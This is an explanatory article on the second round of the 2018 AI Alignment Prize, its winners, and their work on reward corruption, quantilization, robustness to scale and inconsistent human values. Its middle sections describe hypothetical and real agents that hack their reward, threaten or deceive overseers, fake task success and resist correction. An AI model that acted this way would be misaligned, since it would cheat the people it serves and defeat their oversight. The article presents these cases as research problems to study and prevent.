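# The second round of the AI Alignment Prize: the April 2018 winners and what they wrote

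## What was the AI Alignment Prize, and what did the April 2018 announcement say?

The AI Alignment Prize was a cash contest for publicly posted work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it from November 2017 to the end of 2018 on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded it. He spent $60,000 over four rounds, according to the figures for each round on LessWrong's page about the prize, which mistakenly gives the total as $50,000. The second round ended in mid-April 2018, when the organizers awarded $15,000 in total to a long technical paper, a mathematical post and three groups of essays.

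### Some terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In *Knowledge is Freedom*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) treats a policy as a mathematical function that takes an environment as input and returns an action. For example, "heating on below 18 degrees, off above" is a complete policy for a thermostat. A reward function scores states of the world or actions, and engineers build a reinforcement learning agent to get the highest total score it can.

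The score, however, is only somebody's attempt to write down what they want. Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot reward it for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. A weak robot will clean, but a more resourceful one may find that covering the lens is less work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is that a measurement standing in for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes the measurement hard. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the law "simple to understand, impossible to forget once learned", and much of the work that won their prize relates to it.

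### Organizers, money and rules

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) opened the contest in early November with $5,000 and promised more rounds if it went well. They wanted "more and better work" on a problem they considered important and under-studied. No organization backed them. When a reader asked about their own role, the answer was organizing and judging, but Christiano, who funded the prize, made the final decision in both rounds. He also signed the January 2018 post with the first results. Only Mowshowitz and Slepnev signed the April post, where they named him as the funder.

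Besides getting more research, the organizers wanted everyone, including the writers themselves, to take work published outside journals more seriously. They argued in March 2018 that many of the best ideas come from people who write on their own platforms. One reader had commented under the January results that it had never occurred to them that a blog post might count as an entry.

Round-two entries had to contain new ideas about alignment and appear online for the first time between January 15 and March 31, 2018. Entrants had to submit their own work by 9 pm Pacific time on March 31, either by email or as a link in the comments. Entries could be any length. They could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and strategic work included research on the social, economic and political side of the problem. The organizers excluded general AI research. They also excluded work on the dangers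 of existing machine learning systems unless it bore on future systems smarter than humans. A study of bias in loan-scoring software, for example, would not have qualified.

The organizers set no marking criteria and said they would judge subjectively. They guaranteed only a total of at least $10,000, with minimum prizes of $5,000 for first place, $2,000 for second and $1,000 for each other winner.

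The organizers clarified the rules when they answered questions during the first round. Teams and professionals could enter. When a reader who did this work for a living asked whether to leave the field to newcomers, the organizers told them to submit. A paper arguing that alignment is a smaller problem than people think could also qualify. Nobody could win twice in the same round, but a person could submit as many ideas as they liked, preferably as one package. This explains why three of the five awards in April were for a batch of posts.

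### The first round, and what Slepnev told the entrants

Over 40 entries had come in by the end of December 2017, more than the organizers had hoped for. Mowshowitz and colleagues tripled the pool from $5,000 to $15,000. Garrabrant won the first prize of $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that sorts the ways in which optimizing a stand-in for a goal can go wrong. Five others received $2,000 each, including Vanessa Kosoy, who won again in April. The judges said they "aren't fans" of John Maxwell's overall plan for a friendly AI, but they paid him for the philosophical ideas that came with it.

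Slepnev had been emailing feedback to entrants, and he had mostly been repeating one message with small variations. Three days after the results, he posted that message for everyone in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018). He repeatedly criticized entrants for building their proposals out of parts that nobody knows how to make.

He compared alignment to building a bridge from one bank of a river. The near bank has materials that people understand, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. On the far bank they can see desire, empathy, comprehension and respect, which would be very useful for the bridge. But people only recognize what these do, have no idea how they work inside, and can't fetch them until the bridge is built. A plan that starts by giving the AI empathy therefore assumes what it is supposed to achieve.

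Slepnev argued that machine learning doesn't remove the need to understand how human values work, because a network trained to imitate them can pass many tests and still be unsafe. He mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a trained system go badly wrong, and treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. He thought the imitation had to behave like the original for the right reasons, and that we can't know whether it does without understanding the original.

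A commenter reasonably objected that top-down software design starts with vaguely sketched components, so "you haven't specified this part" is a weak criticism at that stage. The commenter considered it progress to break an impossible problem into parts that are merely extremely difficult. Slepnev replied that software was a poor comparison and fundamental science a better one, because people there have to understand things step by step. He suggested that the organizers should perhaps tell contestants to advance the frontier of understanding "by one inch" instead of attempting all of alignment at once. Anyone planning to enter round two could learn from this exchange that one of the judges preferred a small finished result to a grand design.

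### The second round

With several weeks left in the second round, the organizers said entries were coming in more slowly than in the first. They suspected that a second contest was less exciting, and they blamed themselves for not making it clear that the prize was continuing with more money. Late entries made up most of the difference, and the final count was 37.

Garrabrant submitted one of the late entries. On March 28 he listed four of his recent posts, *Knowledge is Freedom*, *Robustness to Scale*, *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* and *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, and said he could not choose one. He thought the posts with the most upvotes were the least important. He asked the judges to choose, and they accepted all four as a single entry.

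The organizers had promised the results by April 15, 2018, and announced them that evening, US time. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the announcement to 3:08 UTC on April 16 in its list of links beneath *Robustness to Scale*. That was 8:08 p.m. on April 15 in California and 11:08 p.m. in New York.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) named five winners, counting the two co-authors who won first prize as one. In the table below, MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Stuart Armstrong of FHI won mainly for *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a post about how an AI might extract one consistent reward function from a person's inconsistent preferences. Kosoy's post concerns quantilization, which means choosing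 at random among the better options of a trusted source of behaviour instead of taking the single best-scoring option. The "MDPs" in its title are Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves from state to state by its actions.

| Award | Winner and affiliation | Work | The organizers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Tom Everitt (Australian National University and DeepMind) and Marcus Hutter (Australian National University) | *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*, a paper | A detailed and rigorous account of where misalignment can come from, which ties together a lot of earlier work |
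| $4,000 | Scott Garrabrant (MIRI) | Posts on LessWrong, among them *Robustness to Scale*, *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* and *Knowledge is Freedom* | Each post is a small but noticeable step, and together they make a sizeable contribution |
| $3,000 | Stuart Armstrong (FHI) | *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* and other posts | Human values can be under-defined in many ways, and Armstrong has been very productive at finding them and suggesting workarounds |
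| $2,000 | Vanessa Kosoy (MIRI) | *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post | Quantilization might reduce the drawbacks of extreme optimization, and a rigorous treatment is welcome |
| $1,000 | Alex Zhu (unaffiliated) | Posts on LessWrong | Good framings of several alignment problems, and a surprising amount of good discussion |

These reasons are modest and fit what Slepnev had been telling people since January. The organizers praised Everitt and Hutter for putting known problems in order and Garrabrant for a number of small steps. They said only that Kosoy's subject "might help", and they didn't credit any winner with a plan to solve alignment.

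Most of the money went to people who already had positions in the field. In its newsletter, MIRI counted three of the winners as its own. Garrabrant was a research fellow there, and Armstrong and Kosoy were research associates. When a reader of the April post suggested donating to the prize through MIRI for the tax advantage, Slepnev replied that the contest had no tie to MIRI or any other organization ("it's just us"). Outsiders won a smaller share than in January, when two unaffiliated writers took $4,000 of the $15,000. In April, Zhu took $1,000 of the same sum. With so few winners, one different decision would have changed that comparison substantially.

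### How good were the entries?

Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote one sentence about the entries as a whole, saying they had once again received "an abundance of worthy entries". They gave one or two sentences of reasons for each winner. They warmly thanked the other entrants for working on the problem but did not comment on what they had written. They named no runners-up and did not estimate how many of the 37 entries had come close to winning.

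This was partly deliberate. After the first round, a reader asked for links to all the submissions, and the reply was that a large part of the prize's value came from directing attention to the winners alone. Entries posted as comments are still public, but those sent by email are not, so outsiders cannot check the judges' choice by comparing the winners with all the other entries.

The size of the prize pool is a better clue to what the organizers thought. In January they had promised to raise the $10,000 minimum if the entries "once again surpass our expectations", and in April they raised it to $15,000. This suggests that the second round was better than they had expected, but the evidence is weak. They never said what they had expected, and the new total was exactly what they had paid out in the previous round, for a slightly larger number of entries.

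### The terms of the third round

In the same post, the organizers opened a third round, to run until June 30, 2018, "largely under the same rules as before". They again asked for technical, philosophical and strategic ideas, took entries in the comments or by email, and offered feedback to people who submitted early, as far as the number of entries allowed. The minimum prize pool stayed at $10,000 and the minimum first prize at $5,000.

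The third round widened the eligibility period to include any work its author had posted publicly since January 1, 2018 and had not submitted to an earlier round. This covered all of round two and the two weeks between the close of the first round on December 31 and the opening of the second on January 15. Someone who had written a good post in February but never thought of entering it could now enter it. Even so, only 12 people took part, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the fourth round more than five months because they feared that two and a half had been too short.

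## What did the two mathematical winners contribute?

Both mathematical entries deal with agents that optimize a flawed score, like the cleaning robot that covers its lens. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter listed the places where a score can differ from what the designers want, and matched them with remedies. Vanessa Kosoy assumed the score is flawed and worked out how hard an agent can optimize it without taking too much risk.

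### How Everitt and Hutter defined misalignment

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) studied an idealized agent that acts at each step and then receives a percept, usually an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can't see the true state of the world, so it learns from the whole history of its actions and percepts.

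The agent is Bayesian, meaning it spreads its belief over many hypotheses about its environment and shifts the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a door opens 90% of the time and that it opens 10% of the time. At first it expects the door to open half the time. After it sees the door open once, the weights move to 90% and 10%, and its forecast rises to 82%. The agent uses its updated beliefs to pick the policy with the highest expected utility. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, utility is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less. Everitt and Hutter admitted that practical systems rarely reason like this, but they expected agents to get closer to it as they became more intelligent.

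Standard models place the agent outside its environment, so its actions cannot alter its own workings. Everitt and Hutter modeled the agent as part of its environment, so its actions can change its sensors, reward function or policy.

Everitt and Hutter defined misalignment as the expected gap between the designer's utility and the agent's utility, over the histories that the agent's starting policy produces. They put both utilities on a common scale so that the choice of units makes no difference. It follows that the designer's expected utility is at least the agent's expected utility minus the misalignment. If the agent's expected utility is 0.9 and the misalignment is 0.2, the designer's expected utility is at least 0.7. This is only a lower bound, and Everitt and Hutter thought that most AI systems of the time did better than their badly chosen reward functions would suggest, because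 the systems were too limited to push those functions to extremes.

### Where a reward can go wrong

Everitt and Hutter looked for sources of misalignment by drawing diagrams of how an agent's action leads to the reward it receives. For each part, they asked whether it could be wrong or misleading, and whether the agent could tamper with it. They did this for systems with a fixed reward function, systems rewarded by a person, and systems that keep learning a reward function from human feedback.

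Their main example of a corrupted reward signal is an imaginary program that looks after a computer system. Its designers carefully wrote its reward function to measure the system's performance and security. One day the program detects that a variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It changes the variable to push its reward far above the normal range, and starts encrypting the system to keep anyone from changing the variable back. An agent can also corrupt its observations. A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime can short-circuit its cameras so that it detects no crime.

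Other parts of the system can fail too:

| Part | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The agent rewrites it | An agent designs its own software update, which always gives it the maximum reward (imagined) |
| Reward function | The designers got it wrong | A boat-racing agent circles in one spot and collects points from the same targets (real) |
| Person giving the reward | The agent applies pressure | A household robot threatens to break its owner's vinyl records unless it gets full reward (imagined) |
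| What that person sees | The agent creates a false appearance | A robot holds its hand where it only looks as if it is gripping an object (real) |
| Feedback data | The agent supplies its own | A program that runs a city approves its own decisions through the residents' web form (imagined) |

Everitt and Hutter considered each of these failures almost total because the shortcut removes nearly all of the agent's incentive to do the intended job. Most of their examples were hypothetical, and they chose them because they were plausible.

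### Remedies, and what decoupled data can fix

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent values a hacked reward as much as an earned one. In Everitt and Hutter's most basic remedy, simulation optimization, the agent imagines possible futures and scores each one with its current reward function. The maintenance program can still imagine changing the variable, but its current reward function would score that future by how well the computers run, so the change would gain it nothing. The method seems to need an agent with an explicit model of the world. It also doesn't help with the surveillance agent, whose current reward function would score blank cameras just as highly.

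Designers also have to choose whether the agent considers future changes to itself. An agent that does will protect its reward function from hackers, but it may also resist its designers' corrections. One that doesn't will accept corrections, but it won't guard against hackers, and it may build helper programs that keep the old goal after the designers correct the main agent.

None of this helps if the agent learns its reward function from bad feedback. To address this, Everitt and Hutter relied heavily on decoupled data, which is feedback about situations other than the one the agent is in. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had worked out the mathematics. It pointed out that in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing can contradict a falsely high reading.

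One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. To see what decoupling does, imagine a house with three rooms, each worth 0 or 1. The kitchen is really worth 1, since there is work to do there, and the hall and shower are worth 0. The robot gets these readings:

| Reading about | Taken in the kitchen | Taken in the hall | Taken in the shower |
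|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary robot gets only one reading per room, taken in that room: kitchen 1, hall 0, shower 1. Even if it knows that at most one room gives false readings, it can't tell which one, if any, so the shower looks as good as the kitchen. A robot with decoupled data gets the whole table, which has a reading of each room from all three rooms. For each room, the readings from the kitchen and the hall agree, so the robot can trust them over the one from the shower and learn the true value.

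Everitt and colleagues proved a general version, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that at most *q* states give false readings. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it gets readings of each state's reward from more than 2*q* states or from a single state known to be safe, such as the laboratory.

The limit on false readings matters because the majority can be wrong if the sensor fails in two of the three rooms. Without any assumption about the corruption, the agent can't tell a house where every reading is right from one where they are all wrong in a consistent way. The vote also fails if the errors come from the people who give the feedback, because someone who misjudges showers will misjudge them from every room.

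Even a robot that knows the shower is worthless will stand in it if its designers built it to maximize the number on its sensor. Everitt and Hutter therefore called simulation optimization the one tool that decoupled data cannot replace. Even with both, a far-sighted agent might feed its reward-learning component false data for a long time, accepting low scores at first to get higher ones later. One defence they described is to train that component on the data the agent would have received under a fixed default policy, which leaves the agent no direct reason to corrupt the real data.

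They ended with four combinations of remedies, and judged that each would give an agent with "seemingly manageable misalignment problems".

### A reader's objections

A reader went through the paper section by section in a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's post announcing the results, and was "hesitant to call any of these paths aligned". The reader objected that the paper's definition of misalignment compares two utilities under one policy, when the important question is how good the agent's preferred policy is for the human.

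Suppose the agent and the designer agree about everything that happens under policy A, so misalignment there is zero. The agent's utility function may still rank policy B far higher, and B may be terrible for the designer. The reader also noted that two parties could want the same policy and still count as misaligned because one utility varies more widely than the other. The common scale in the June version resolves the simplest cases of this. The problem with policy B is more serious. The inequality holds for the policy the agent actually follows, but designers can't use it until they know what that policy is, which is what they hoped to find out.

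The reader's other main objection was that decoupled data doesn't solve the problem of induction, which here means predicting the value of situations unlike any the agent has information about. An agent could have plenty of accurate feedback about ordinary life, and stories about states it has never seen, and still go wrong in a situation that no human ever mentioned. The theorem about majority votes doesn't help, because it requires readings about every state.

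The reader also had doubts about the default policy. If the default is to do nothing, the agent will base its goal on an imaginary world in which its programmers are confused and trying to repair it.

Everitt thanked the reader and promised to update the draft within a few weeks, after moving continents. A public draft of *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* (2018) is dated April 27, and a further revision, with the title slightly rearranged, is dated June 22. The June version has the label that the reader had suggested for a footnote, but its section on decoupled data is unfinished. Sentences break off, and one passage repeats for more than a page. Everitt and Hutter left open how rich the feedback would have to be.

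### From misalignment to reward tampering

Everitt used the same remedies in his 2018 doctoral thesis. In 2019, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues replaced the winning paper with a narrower one, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They renamed most of the remedies (simulation optimization became "current-RF optimization", with RF for reward function) and dropped the general measure of misalignment. Instead they asked whether tampering would get a given type of agent more reward. This is much closer to what the reader had wanted, since it is about what agents would choose to do, although nothing shows that the comment led to the change.

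Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change which objects are rewarded. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collecting both. An agent that evaluates possible futures with its current reward function, and foresees that the function may change, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that evaluates futures the same way but ignores possible changes neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the real goal heads for the user as soon as it can.

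These results depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to look more cooperative.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of the day mostly could not tamper seriously, but that they expected the problem to become more common as agents improved. They had not yet turned their designs into practical algorithms. They also acknowledged that designers who prevent tampering must still specify a good reward function, so the reader's question about unfamiliar situations remained open.

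### Quantilization

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, makes an agent optimize less hard, which may help when nobody can supply a reliable reward function. It starts from trusted behaviour, such as the choices a careful person would make and how often they would make them. The agent ranks these actions by its flawed score and draws from, say, the best 10%, in proportion to how likely the person was to take each one.

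Suppose the person is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, and the one with the highest score is a disaster. An agent that maximizes the score takes that action every time. A quantilizer picks at random from the top 100, so it takes the disastrous action with probability 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the person.

The same reasoning works for any hidden cost that is never negative. Sampling from the best 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as before, so each action's contribution to the expected cost rises at most tenfold, and so does the total. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Sampling from the best 1% would give the agent higher scores, but the factor would be 100, and the probability of the disaster could reach 0.1.

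In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues used a similar method against corrupted rewards. Their agent looks at every state, picks one at random from those with high reward readings, and stays there. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt and truly good states are common, the agent loses at most about 6% of the highest possible reward in the long run, while an agent that goes for the highest reading can lose nearly all of it. In real tasks, an agent can rarely stay in one state. Their version for other cases has to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state, and they called it unsuitable for practical use.

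### What Kosoy proved

Quantilization is harder when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. An agent that samples from the best 10% at each of three steps can be 1,000 times as likely as the trusted person to take a particular course of action, and this factor grows with every step.

Kosoy's winning post deals with this for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In these, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, and every state has a reward. Kosoy added an unknown penalty for each state. The penalties can't be negative, and their expected value under the trusted policy is at most 1. The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the penalties these limits allow.

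Kosoy showed that the opponent's best move is easy to describe. For each state, compare how often the agent visits it with how often the trusted policy does, with later visits counting for less. The opponent puts the whole penalty on the state where this ratio is highest. The agent should therefore maximize

expected reward − *η* × (the highest ratio for any state),

where *η* sets how seriously it takes hidden penalties. Let a bold policy earn 0.9 and make some state ten times as frequent, while a cautious one earns 0.7 and makes no state more than twice as frequent. With *η* at 0.01, the bold policy wins by 0.80 to 0.68. With *η* at 0.05, the cautious one wins by 0.60 to 0.40. A policy that enters a state the trusted policy never visits has an infinite ratio, which rules it out completely.

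Kosoy called the best policy in this sense quantilal. There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. If each later step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the policy can depend on the current state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose at random.

Kosoy also gave a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It finds the guaranteed value exactly and the policy to any desired accuracy. On April 12, three days before the prize results, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed how to find an exact policy in polynomial time. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting, a strong result for an idea whose general version had looked impractical a year earlier.

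The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If that policy ends in disaster half the time, a policy that doubles the risk may end in disaster every time. The limit also reduces performance, because it applies to excellent actions as well as terrible ones. In the simple one-step case with a factor of ten, if people make an excellent move once in a million tries, the agent can make it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Kosoy's agent also has to know the states and their transition probabilities in advance. Kosoy left learning them along the way, and handling states that the agent can't fully observe, to future work.

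It also requires knowing how often the trusted policy visits each state. In practice, engineers would probably have to estimate this by training a model to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a weakness in a related method, KL regularization, which penalizes an agent for straying from such an imitation. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitator has too little information to rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it gives them a non-negligible probability, which the agent can exploit. Policies that come close to maximizing reward tend to have short descriptions, and an imitator that allows for many possibilities is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. A quantilizer that relied on an imitator would have a similar problem. If a person would never take some disastrous action but the imitator gives it a probability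 of 0.001, a quantilizer that can multiply probabilities by ten could take it one time in a hundred.

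## What did the three winners who wrote essays argue?

Everitt, Hutter and Kosoy worked with idealized mathematical agents. Scott Garrabrant, Stuart Armstrong and Alex Zhu wrote less formal posts about questions that come up before anyone can build such an agent, such as what a person's values are when they conflict.

### Garrabrant on scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant asked what happens to an alignment plan if the AI is stronger or weaker than its designers assumed.

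Some plans work only while the AI isn't too capable. Suppose a company rewards an AI for profit and tries to block every way of making money except selling good products. A weak AI will sell good products, but a stronger one may find a way the company missed, such as bribing inspectors. Garrabrant called this a failure of robustness to scaling up. He suggested checking for it by imagining that the AI has maximized its target and asking what the world would look like.

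Other plans fail when the AI isn't capable enough, which is a failure of robustness to scaling down. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts people and takes only actions that the predicted people would approve of. This works if the predictions are perfect, but otherwise the errors can multiply as the system stacks predictions on top of each other. If each of 100 predictions has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. The system could end up pursuing a more or less random goal. Garrabrant asked only that a weak version fail gracefully, even if it can't do the job.

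An alignment plan can also depend on two parts of the AI being about equally strong. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems, a proposer that improves faster than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Garrabrant called this a failure of robustness to relative scale.

He accepted that people might have to build systems that fail these tests, but he wanted them to do so knowingly. He was worried because he thought AI was still near the start of an S-shaped curve of progress, so its abilities could grow very quickly.

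At least some researchers adopted the vocabulary. In later comments, one reader said they used the terms "all the time", and another said they routinely judged proposals by asking whether they were robust to scaling up. A third still used the idea to explain why MIRI's kind of research was useful, but had known it before the post and wasn't sure anyone had learned it there.

Readers disagreed about scaling down. One commenter saw little reason for concern if engineers can check by experiment that a component's ability is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. The commenter also thought experiments could settle many worries about relative scale, and expected one more training step to make a model only slightly better. Another reader replied that a model trained on both sides of an asymmetric game, such as proposing and checking, may improve much faster on one side. The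 first commenter agreed that this was the interesting case.

In July 2022, a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture wrote that scaling down mattered more than they had thought. They had read it as a criticism of plans that work only with a perfect AI, and nobody had such a plan. They then noticed it applies to any argument that completely solving one subproblem would solve alignment. For example, if researchers could read everything a neural network computes, they could catch every dangerous plan before the AI acted on it. But the argument fails if they can read only most of it, because a dangerous plan may be in the rest.

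A reader pointed out that this changes the concept, since Garrabrant weakened the AI and the newer version weakens the method for controlling it. The author agreed and considered the change a generalization. I don't think the commenter's position conflicts with the 2022 argument. The commenter's experiments help when engineers know how much ability is enough and can measure it, while the 2022 argument is about methods for which nobody knows how much is enough.

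Garrabrant's other three entries, also linked in the organizers' announcement, are less well known. In *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, he wrote that researchers have to learn from substitutes because nobody can yet test a superintelligent AI, and by the time anyone can, it will probably be too late. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Current machine learning systems allow quick experiments, but they may give false comfort because they aren't very smart. Humans are smarter but hard to see inside. Groups, in which he included evolution, help correct the habit of picturing an AI as a person, but he thought they were probably the worst source overall. Abstract models can describe an agent far smarter than any of these, though perhaps one that nobody could build. A reader distrusted any result from abstract models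 that the other sources didn't confirm. Garrabrant replied that abstract models mostly give upper limits on ability and the other sources mostly give lower limits, so a mismatch is a reason for wide error bars.

*Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* is about a common survey question, which asks when AGI will arrive assuming that no other catastrophe happens first. Garrabrant imagined Alice, who thinks that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years, and that without AGI a nuclear war is equally likely at any time in the same period. If she ignores war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. If she assumes that AGI comes before any war, early dates become more likely, because AGI in year 10 has a 90% chance of coming before a war and AGI in year 90 has only a 10% chance. Garrabrant put her new median at 33 years, but that is the mean. The median is about 29, and the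 error doesn't affect his point. He proposed a sampling procedure that recovers the 50-year median, but it relies on the two risks being independent. A reader doubted that they are, because military conflict makes nuclear war more likely and also speeds up computing, as it did with the early computer ENIAC.

Of the four, Garrabrant thought most highly of *Knowledge is Freedom*, which had the fewest upvotes. In it he defined knowledge by what an agent can do. Suppose an agent could press either a red button or a green one. It knows whether the sky is blue if it could also follow the policy "red if the sky is blue, green if not", and likewise for any other pair of policies open to it. It follows that an agent with a real choice can't know its own action. If it did, it could follow the policy "press green if I press red, and red if I don't", which is a contradiction. Garrabrant also pointed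 out the odd result that an agent with only one possible action knows everything. When a reader asked why anyone would define knowledge this way, he said he was confused about decision theory and hoped a new starting point would help.

### Armstrong on inconsistent values

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong tried to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single reward function. He thought earlier attempts had been too elegant. Some kept only a small part of what people care about, such as pleasure, and others analyzed one tiny problem in great depth. He aimed for a merely adequate method that would avoid outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values and let any strong value strongly affect the result unless the person's other values weigh firmly against it.

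The AI first gives each of the person's values a weight from 0 to 100. It also works out how far each value endorses or opposes each possible reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then multiplies weights by endorsements and adds everything up. Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose the weights are 40 and 60, and each value fully endorses its own reward. The combined reward is then

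40 × (bacon) + 60 × (slimness).

Always eating bacon scores 40 and never eating it scores 60. If eating it occasionally gives half the bacon reward and 90% of the slimness reward, it scores 74, so the AI will help the person do that.

Armstrong distinguished not wanting something from wanting its opposite. Someone who thinks "I'm not worried about my weight" doesn't want to be fat. In his scheme, this lack of concern can reduce the importance of slimness to zero but can't make it negative.

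Preferences that the person hasn't formed yet are harder to handle. Suppose free liposuction becomes available, so the person could eat bacon and still have the figure they want, but they have never thought about it. They will be against it if the AI starts its description with "lazy people can cheat by...", and in favour if it starts with "efficient people can optimise by...". An AI that asked them could therefore determine the answer by its choice of wording. Armstrong proposes that the AI consider many possible futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI, and use the average weight across them. If the person ends up opposed with a weight of 30 in half of those futures and doesn't mind in the other half, the AI uses a weight of 15.

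The same averaging handles values that change. If the AI foresees that a strict dieter will soon give up and accept their weaknesses, it gives slimness a low weight now, though the dieter might well object. The averaging also handles values that rest on false beliefs, such as the belief that it is acceptable to harm pigs because only humans have souls, since the AI can consider what the person would think after dropping the belief.

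People also have values about their values, such as "short-term desires matter less", and these can form loops. Armstrong's method is to put the values in some order, let each one adjust the weights of those after it without taking any below zero, and average the results over all possible orders. For example, two values might have weights of 10 and 6 and fully oppose each other. If the stronger goes first, the results are 10 and 0. If the weaker goes first, they are 4 and 6. The averages are 7 and 3. Armstrong told readers who didn't like maths that they could skip this part, because there was "no real insight here". Finally, he let the person's values change the method itself.

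He listed several problems he hadn't solved. Some people want a moral theory to apply completely, and would see 99.99% as a failure. Others would reject whatever answer the AI gave, simply because they don't like being told what they want. If a person wants to agree with the AI, the AI may have a reason to manipulate them into agreeing.

The biggest gap is in the averaging. Armstrong said clearly that the method still needs a definition of a future without undue influence, which he called "vitally important" but left for later. The method's protection against manipulation depends entirely on that definition, so the proposal is close to what Slepnev had warned entrants about in January, a plan with a crucial part that nobody knows how to make.

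Readers liked the aim but found the post hard to follow. One gave up partway through and asked for a reason and an example with each formal choice. Armstrong replied that not all of his choices had deep justifications, and promised to rework the post. Another reader imagined a man who picks at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats, and asked whether the AI would notice that he has no values or invent some. Armstrong expected it to project ordinary human traits onto him and settle on something like "crazy basic human". He said nobody can infer an irrational agent's values without making assumptions.

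### Why behaviour alone can't reveal preferences

Armstrong's entry also included a proof of this, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what someone does and works out what reward function they are pursuing. The organizers accepted the paper although it had come out the month before the round opened, but they cited only his posts in their reasons for the award.

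Armstrong and Mindermann described a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
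| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the values are |

A perfect maximizer of a reward and a perfect minimizer of its negative do the same thing in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer wouldn't help it tell the two apart. But the choice matters a great deal for an AI that is trying to help. If it treats the person as a perfect minimizer, it will bring coffee.

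Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argued that choosing the simplest one doesn't work here. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the opposite is about equally simple. Explanations like those in the table are even simpler, because a program can build them from the behaviour with almost nothing added, while a realistic explanation also has to describe which of the person's actions are mistakes.

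This part of the argument is not a full proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claimed the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. The basic result, that any reward function fits any behaviour with a suitable planner, doesn't depend on program length.

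They concluded that designers have to supply assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and compared this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Armstrong told a reader of his winning post that almost everyone agrees that people are less rational when drunk, and that being swayed by an irrelevant number is a bias and not a preference. An AI could start from judgements like these. The paper appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites it.

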